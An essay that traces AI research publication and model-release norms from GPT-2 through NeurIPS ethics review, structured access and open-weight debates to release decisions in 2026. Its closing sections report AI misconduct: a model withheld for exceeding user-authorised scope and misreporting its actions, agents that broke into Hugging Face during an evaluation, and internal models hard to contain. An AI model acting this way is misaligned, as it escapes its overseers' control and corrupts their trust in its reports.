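A quiet period after a release may mean only that nobody has made the technique easy to use yet. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in a video, had existed for three years without becoming an easy-to-use product, and its creators had not shared their code.

Ovadya and Whittlestone acknowledged several problems with limiting release. Two harmless papers may be dangerous in combination. Research often advances in such small steps that nobody can say which one crossed a line. Some goals are inherently dual-use, since a program that holds a convincing conversation can comfort people or manipulate them. A group that ignores an agreement to hold back may gain an advantage over those who keep it. They argued that slowing the spread of a harmful tool can still be worthwhile if people use the time to build defenses.

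In a companion paper, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, asked why people who had heard the same arguments still disagreed. Their starting point was the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. One of its principles calls for restricting access when misuse would probably endanger the public, and another says that AI research should remain open to all. Some people value openness for its own sake, but Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most of the dispute came down to three kinds of belief:

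- **Risks.** Is misuse the greater danger, or the concentration of power in a few wealthy laboratories and countries?
- **Efficacy.** Will restraint buy useful time, or will another group soon release the same thing?
- **Future needs.** Are much more dangerous systems coming soon enough to justify building institutions now?

The quarrel over GPT-2 fits this scheme fairly well. Gokaslan and Cohen disputed efficacy, the EFF stressed the power of private laboratories, and Clark argued mostly from future needs. Research could help with the question of efficacy, since replication times bear directly on it, but no experiment in 2019 could show how dangerous the models of the next decade would be.

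Whittlestone and Ovadya also observed that even under existing norms, most researchers did not publish fully working systems, often for practical or commercial reasons. Like Brundage and colleagues, they worried that concerns about misuse could become a pretext for secrecy, and they wanted established procedures for deciding on restrictions. They called on publication venues and laboratories to try different approaches and report the results.

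### The NeurIPS experiment of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a broader impact statement, a section on the possible social consequences of the work, "both positive and negative". Researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that the requirement did not apply. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Reviewers checked whether it was adequate but could not reject a paper over the statement alone.

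The conference added a separate ethics review. Reviewers could flag a paper, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that the advisers received 13 papers. NeurIPS rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. The program chairs attributed the four rejections to ethical considerations, but Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) write in *Examining responsibility and deliberation* that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020.

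Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. To count the papers that had in effect opted out, the team treated any statement over 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. They classed 185 papers, or 10%, as opting out. The rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimization, but only 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Although NeurIPS had allowed theorists to opt out, three quarters of theory papers made a genuine attempt at a statement.

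The statements emphasised positive impacts more than negative ones. On average, each used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, and words for strengths outnumbered words for limitations by about two to one. These counts are crude, because an author can describe a serious danger without using any of the listed words. The sample also leaves out rejected papers. Still, one would expect this pattern when authors describe the harms of their own work to the people deciding whether to publish it. Ashurst and colleagues pointed to this incentive and to the lack of any reward for serious effort. They also found some thorough and thoughtful statements, and cautioned that one year with light guidance could not show the rule's full potential.

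Authors mostly complained that the requirement was confusing. In a survey reported in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020), more than 75% of those who had submitted papers believed that NeurIPS had not considered the statements at all. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. The name added to the confusion because the US National Science Foundation uses "broader impacts" for the benefits that applicants promise in grant proposals. Some authors therefore thought NeurIPS wanted a list of benefits, while others thought it wanted only risks.

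### From statement to checklist

In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and social impact, saying that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors had to state whether they had discussed potential negative impacts, but could put the discussion wherever it fitted.

NeurIPS expanded the ethics review at the same time. It recruited 105 ethics reviewers and gave them every flagged paper, including those with little chance of acceptance, because the organisers wanted to educate authors more than to police them. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Eight papers were accepted on ethical conditions, which all eight met. The chairs rejected another because its authors could not have made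 the necessary changes in time.

Many of the problems, such as using datasets that their creators had withdrawn or collecting personal data without consent, had little to do with publication norms. Others were more relevant. Some papers presented text or image generators that could be used in misinformation campaigns, and some described attacks on public systems that the authors had not reported to the operators before submitting.

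The flags were unreliable. In 97% of cases, only one of a paper's reviewers raised the flag. NeurIPS also sent 882 papers to two independent committees to test consistency. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Less than one would be expected by chance, but a flag still depended heavily on who read the paper. Where two ethics reviewers assessed a flagged paper, both saw no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed in roughly another quarter. Late in the process, the chairs searched for keywords and found some papers that reviewers had missed.

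NeurIPS (2025) still required the checklist but no section titled "broader impacts", though it told authors they should consider negative effects. The 2026 rules are the same on this point. Under its code of ethics, NeurIPS (2026) also expects authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as making users accept a code of conduct, and to follow responsible disclosure when they expose a security flaw. It also expects them to give enough information for others to reproduce the results, so an author with a risky model has to satisfy both demands. Ethics reviewers comment on flagged papers but cannot reject them, though the program chairs can in extreme cases.

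### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

While NeurIPS was revising its rule, the Partnership on AI was finishing two years of consultations, including workshops with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and at NeurIPS 2020. Some researchers told it that the consequences of their work were not their business, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Its white paper, published on 6 May 2021, addressed three audiences and described its advice as a first step.

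**Individual researchers** should report more in their papers (recommendation 1) and make discussing consequences a normal part of research (recommendation 2). Each paper should state what it contributes and why, what its consequences might be, and how much computing power the work took. Reporting the computing power helps others reproduce the results and indicates which attackers could afford to do so.

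The Partnership wanted the effort to grow with the size of the contribution. Everyone who improves facial recognition faces the same worry about surveillance, and repeating it in every paper would teach readers nothing. Researchers making a small improvement could cite an existing discussion and add a sentence or two on what their work changes, but those reporting a breakthrough should write at length. This also limits the added workload, which the white paper lists among its main risks because researchers already struggle to meet deadlines and conferences are short of reviewers.

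The rule misses some cases, because even a small improvement can bring a harmful technology into wide use. The Partnership left such cases to the separate risk review in recommendation 6. It also feared that authors would understate their contribution to avoid the work. This risk seems minor at conferences that select for novelty, because understating a contribution could get the paper rejected.

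Open discussion might also give attackers a guide. The Partnership suggested that authors submit the full discussion for review but redact parts of it before publication. Redaction would keep the details from attackers, but also from outside researchers who might work on a defense.

**Research leaders** should review possible consequences earlier (recommendation 3) and commend people who identify them (recommendation 4). A review at the planning stage can still change the project. By the time a paper is ready, the team has usually collected its data and built its system, so the remaining choices are mostly about disclosure. The Partnership suggested anything from regular conversations to a formal approval process, preferably with advice from social scientists and people whom the work might affect. Some companies already had internal reviews but rarely published the details, so outsiders could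 not tell what the reviewers considered.

However, a team may become less careful after a review if it believes it has found every risk but has missed a serious one. The Partnership therefore wanted leaders to repeat the review as a project develops. Recommendation 4 addresses the risk that researchers who point out dangers will lose funding, have a paper rejected or delayed, or attract public anger. Praise from a manager does little to make up for a lost publication, so this recommendation depends a good deal on what conferences do.

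**Conferences and journals** should judge how well authors engage with the consequences of their work as part of ordinary peer review (recommendation 5) and set up a separate process to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands (recommendation 6). Reviewers would mark a paper down for a thin discussion of consequences, much as they do for a thin survey of earlier work. A panel from several disciplines would assess the risk of publication. If it found a serious risk, it would first look for a way to publish safely, such as redaction, staged release or giving the code only to vetted people.

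The Partnership had two reasons for the separation. A machine-learning reviewer can tell whether a discussion is careful, but may know little about fraud or policing. More importantly, if the same discussion could get the paper rejected, authors would learn to leave out the worst risks. The Partnership therefore told conferences not to rely on authors' own accounts when judging danger. The separation cannot remove this incentive completely, because describing an alarming misuse may still draw the panel's attention to a paper it would otherwise never have seen.

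The white paper also acknowledged the objection that such rules become box-ticking. Slow reviews, vague criteria and requirements that authors can meet without thinking would, it warned, cause resentment and could turn researchers against better rules later. It recommended guidance and worked examples, and described the NeurIPS checklist as a step in the right direction. It also said that most research should be shared as widely as possible, that redaction and staged release should be rare, and that there was a risk of researchers avoiding fundamental work with no obvious social benefit.

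### What became of the advice

Conferences now do much of what recommendations 5 and 6 describe. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to reward authors for being open about negative impacts, and it was still recruiting ethics reviewers in 2026. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) lists a separate ethics committee as one of the three approaches computing conferences use. It is hard to credit the white paper with this, because NeurIPS had started its ethics review in 2020 and announced its checklist in March 2021, and the Partnership cited the conference's work as a precedent.

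The best evidence on whether such reviews change research comes from another large conference, ICLR, which publishes its reviews of rejected papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 submissions with ethics flags between 2022 and 2026. They traced 446 that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere in a new version. In 217 of these, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76 (17%) had changes in methods or procedures, such as removing identifying details or restricting access to data.

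Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. Some flags were probably mistaken, if ICLR's reviewers resembled those at NeurIPS in 2021, and an author who ignores a mistaken flag has done nothing wrong. Even so, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after rejection. The team invited 25 researchers to interviews, and three agreed. One of them called peer review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

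Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, so that concerns carry over to the next conference. They also propose an ethics review before the full submission, while authors can still change their data collection and experiments. The Partnership had asked research leaders for much the same thing in recommendation 3, but a conference could require it for submission.

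## From publishing papers to controlling access to models, 2020 to 2026

Peer review covers only work submitted as a paper. The Partnership on AI's six recommendations were similarly limited because they did not cover deployment. When they appeared in May 2021, OpenAI had been offering GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, as a service for almost a year. Anyone could read the paper on GPT-3, but people could use the model only through OpenAI's servers and on its terms. The debate therefore shifted from what a paper should reveal to who may use a model and for what.

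### GPT-3 as a paid service

In June 2020 OpenAI launched an application programming interface (API) that lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive a continuation. The weights stay on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing this over publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research. Few organisations except large companies could have used the weights of the largest models, which were expensive and difficult to run. Finally, OpenAI could respond to misuse of the API, whereas with an open model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

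OpenAI compared controlled access with its release of GPT-2, when it had worried that nobody could prevent malicious use once the model was public. With controlled access, it approved customers one at a time and reviewed each product before it went live. Reviewers asked who the users would be and how open-ended the product was, because a program that writes any text on request is easier to abuse than one with a narrow purpose. OpenAI cut off customers who used the model for spam, harassment or astroturfing.

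After two years of running the service, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. This is a fairly strong argument for access that a developer can adjust, because rules written in advance would have focused on the wrong kinds of misuse.

### Shevlane's case for structured access

Toby Shevlane, who had worked with Allan Dafoe on the offense-defense balance of publication, turned this kind of arrangement into a general proposal in *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane argued that a trained model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool. Publication norms had treated models as information, so the only choice was how much to disclose. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them what they would need to rebuild or alter it.

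Shevlane thought selective disclosure was bound to work badly for this kind of information, because no amount of know-how enables only the good uses. Microsoft researchers had run into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. A developer also can't take information back, or stop the first recipients from passing it on.

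His alternative needs two sets of controls:

- **Use controls** determine who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the model, for example by filtering its output, or into the procedure around it, by vetting users, limiting how much they can generate and watching for abuse.
- **Modification and reproduction controls** stop users from getting around the use controls. Without them, someone can retrain a carefully built model until it does what its developer had prevented.

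By this standard, GPT-2's release was not structured access. OpenAI had held back the larger versions, but the smaller models were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, and anyone who downloaded them could modify them freely.

In a shorter essay, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connected the proposal to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that it is often too late to reverse a technology's effects by the time they are clear. A developer that runs a model as a service can wait for evidence of its effects and then restrict what the model may do.

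### Safety and secrecy point the same way

The difficulty is that keeping models private, the safer choice, was now also the profitable one. Shevlane himself listed competitive advantage among laboratories' motives for doing so. In September 2020, OpenAI announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Giansiracusa (2022), in *In the Name of Openness*, called GPT-3 "application open but research closed" and pointed out that only Microsoft got the model itself. Other customers could pay between 0.1 and 7 cents to generate about a thousand words, but could not examine the weights.

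OpenAI had not sold access to GPT-2, so withholding it meant giving something up. It did sell access to GPT-3, so outsiders could no longer infer much about its motives from its decision to keep the weights private. OpenAI openly listed the commercial reason first, which partly met the standard that Brundage and colleagues had set in 2018. But a better test of sincerity is whether a developer accepts controls that go against its own interests, such as turning away paying customers or letting someone else decide who gets access.

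Restricting access to models can hinder outside research. OpenAI's academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants in its first months and accepted very few. Shevlane suggested that researchers could send their analysis code to the developer, which would run it on the private model and return the results. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, still described closed release as an obstacle to outside safety research. They attributed closed release to both commercial concerns and growing concerns about misuse.

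In response to the charge that structured access concentrates power, Shevlane also argued that publishing a model lets users do as they please with it but gives them no say over what others do. Nor does wide availability always favour the weak. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but they mostly add to the power of the police, and employees cannot turn workplace surveillance software on their boss. If the aim is shared control, governments or an independent body could set the rules of access. This is a good reply to people who equate openness with democracy, but a weaker defence of the arrangement that existed, in which, as Shevlane acknowledged, OpenAI made the decisions about GPT-3 itself.

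### Six levels of release

Irene Solaiman, first author on OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, later moved to Hugging Face, where she set out the release options more fully. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from most closed to most open. More openness makes outside audits and research easier but makes risks harder to control.

| Level | What it allows | What it loses | Example |
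|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Study by the developer's own staff | Outside checks; the public sees only samples the developer picks | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Study of effects between stages | Speed, and the whole benefit if the model leaks | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through a simple website or app | Most outside research | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Building products, some research, tracking of users | Outside study of the data and other unreleased parts | GPT-3 |
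| Downloadable | Running, studying and modifying the weights | Most ability to track misuse or keep filters in place | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, plus study of the training data and code | Any means of restricting who has access | BLOOM |

Staged release fits this list a little awkwardly because it describes a change in access over time, while the other five describe access at a given moment. A developer can host a model first and offer it for download later. In 2022, for example, Stability AI released a hosted version of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, and planned to release the weights afterwards. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

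Stability AI had meant to publish them anyway, so the leak mainly took away time, which is all that a staged release provides. Solaiman wrote that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so 12 days was too short to learn much. She concluded that developers who stage a release must build in safety measures from the start and guard against leaks. She also thought that restricting downloads to approved people was unreliable, because researchers share things with colleagues, though it still makes access somewhat harder.

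### Weights that nobody can recall

In May 2022 Meta offered researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry the weights of OPT-175B, a model the same size as GPT-3, along with the training code and a daily log of its development. Giansiracusa sided with Meta, arguing that nobody can keep a technology hidden forever, so society does better to study and regulate it. He also doubted that offering a model as a service did much to prevent disinformation when 10,000 words cost a cent, and he expected policing customers to be as hard as moderating social media.

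By 2024 OpenAI accepted much of the case for openness. In a comment to the US government on models with widely available weights, OpenAI (2024) said such models helped academics study how models work internally, let people run them on their own devices and encouraged creative modifications. Many companies also published weights to compete for staff and outside developers. Solaiman argued more broadly that access keeps a few rich companies from controlling the field and the story told about it.

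However, OpenAI described how it and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and had disrupted their work. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without using OpenAI's service. The case shows that a developer can intervene when it offers a model as a service. It is weaker evidence that open weights would have done serious damage, since OpenAI did not say how much the models had helped the hackers or what the hackers used afterwards.

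Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues addressed that gap in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. Their test has six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
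3. Establish what defenses already exist.
4. Gather evidence of what an open model would add.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

For example, a model that writes fluent emails adds little to the risk of phishing if criminals can already write them and the hard part is getting past spam filters. It may add a lot if it can research each victim and conduct the whole conversation. Shevlane and Dafoe had asked a similar question about counterfactual possession, but the newer test compares the model with other tools as well as with the same knowledge from another source.

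Tests of open-weight models have to account for what users can change. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 comment that a developer should fine-tune the model as an attacker would before testing it, and should not count on safeguards that a user can remove. It followed this approach in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cybersecurity tasks. That version still performed worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered, and only slightly better in biology than other open-weight models. The comparison with other open-weight models is more useful, because OpenAI monitored the use of o3 but cannot monitor a model that people download.

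The marginal-risk test has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of successive GPT-2 models. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases could add a great deal of risk in total even if each one adds little.

### Release decisions in 2026

Anthropic's release of its Mythos models is probably the clearest example of structured access so far. The company first limited Claude Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations because it believed no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, it released a public version, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

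The June announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described two versions of the same underlying model. In Fable 5, safeguards detected questions on some dangerous topics and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the safeguards sometimes redirected harmless requests. Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards in Mythos 5 and released it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in a programme run with the US government.

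On 9 November 2026, Anthropic kept the arrangement for its next generation of models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is available to all users, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic withholds particular abilities from particular people and gives the public the rest of the same model, whereas in 2019 OpenAI could withhold abilities only by holding back the larger versions of GPT-2.

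Giving defenders a head start also revives responsible disclosure, which suits models that find software vulnerabilities better than it suited GPT-2. OpenAI's critics objected in 2019 that GPT-2 had no vendor to warn and no flaw to patch, but both exist when a model finds a vulnerability in software. OpenAI recommended a similar approach in its 2024 comment, arguing that the most advanced capabilities of the day would eventually spread widely and that defenders should use the time until then.

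In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to use it in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex the following month. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope the user had authorised and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

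Both evaluations concern the model's own conduct. Either fault could harm an honest customer with an ordinary task, so vetting customers would not help. The two kinds of risk can also arise together. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. One was preliminary evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, a concern partly about what people would do with the model. The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI's unreleased agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated misuse and misalignment, a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, as joint concerns in any external release.

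In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. These concerns challenge an assumption behind the debate since 2019, that keeping a model inside the company is among the safest options.

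The sources were anonymous, and people alarmed by a model have more reason to contact a journalist than people who aren't. Neither company disputed the account in the replies Mills reported. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company's responsibility began in training. If so, deciding who gets access to a model comes too late to address part of the danger. Keeping the best models internal would also leave a few companies with tools that nobody else could use or check, as advocates of openness had feared from the start.

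### Later verdicts on GPT-2

Jack Clark, who had made OpenAI's public case in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, revisited the GPT-2 release in June 2024 in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2024). He was hard on himself and his former colleagues. His essay is most useful for separating three questions that people often treat as one: whether the feared harm occurred, whether the delay prevented any harm, and whether the precedent was worth setting.

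Clark wrote that every malicious use on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. He thought the effects had so far been less significant than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use of language models had probably been producing low-grade content for money, which was not on the list. Clark attributed the error to imagining what "an evil OpenAI" would do. Few organisations had OpenAI's level of skill, and misuse became common only when simple interfaces let anyone try it. Ovadya and Whittlestone had made the same point about ease of use in 2019. Critics who still called GPT-2 a false alarm in 2026 were therefore right about the model and its timing, but less right about the malicious uses OpenAI had listed.

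Anyone has been able to download the full GPT-2 since November 2019. If the expected harms came mainly from later and better systems, withholding the largest version for nine months can't have prevented much. In a 2024 comment, OpenAI said it released the full weights because it had seen no significant misuse. It didn't mention the Brown students' copy, which was already public when OpenAI released the weights.

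Clark suspected that the delay had even been counterproductive. He thought people saw OpenAI break with a norm and wanted to correct for it, and that there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had simply published. He named Grover, CTRL and the Brown students' OpenGPT-2 as examples. His explanation is plausible for OpenGPT-2, since nobody needs to copy a model they can download. It fits Grover less well, because its developers built it to study how to detect fake news. Fewer copies would not have meant less access, because the original would have been available to everyone from February.

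Clark was more persuasive on cost. He estimated that training GPT-2 cost roughly $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024, and Willison's figure was lower still. He wrote that "you cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in half a decade. Such a fall in cost rules out lasting control of a model at a fixed level of ability, but a delay can still give people time to fix a problem if it is one they can fix.

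Defenders of the precedent point to later models. Solaiman argued in 2023 that careful release of weaker systems prepares the field for stronger ones. She also found that restricted access to language models had become more common since GPT-2, especially at large companies. The timing is consistent with GPT-2's influence but doesn't prove it, because models were also becoming more expensive and more commercially valuable over the same years. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-3 service is better evidence, because it presented the API as a solution to a problem the company had encountered with GPT-2.

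Clark now thought that departing from a norm because of an imagined future provokes a reaction, and he feared that AI policy in 2024 was repeating the mistake with stricter proposals, such as licences to develop AI. He still supported one request from the 2019 announcement, that governments systematically monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. He mainly regretted that OpenAI had warned about impersonation without running an experiment on it, though it had tested whether readers believed synthetic news. The decisions of 2026 rest on more testing, but outsiders still have to take most of the results on trust, as the EFF complained in 2019, because the companies hold both the models and the tests.
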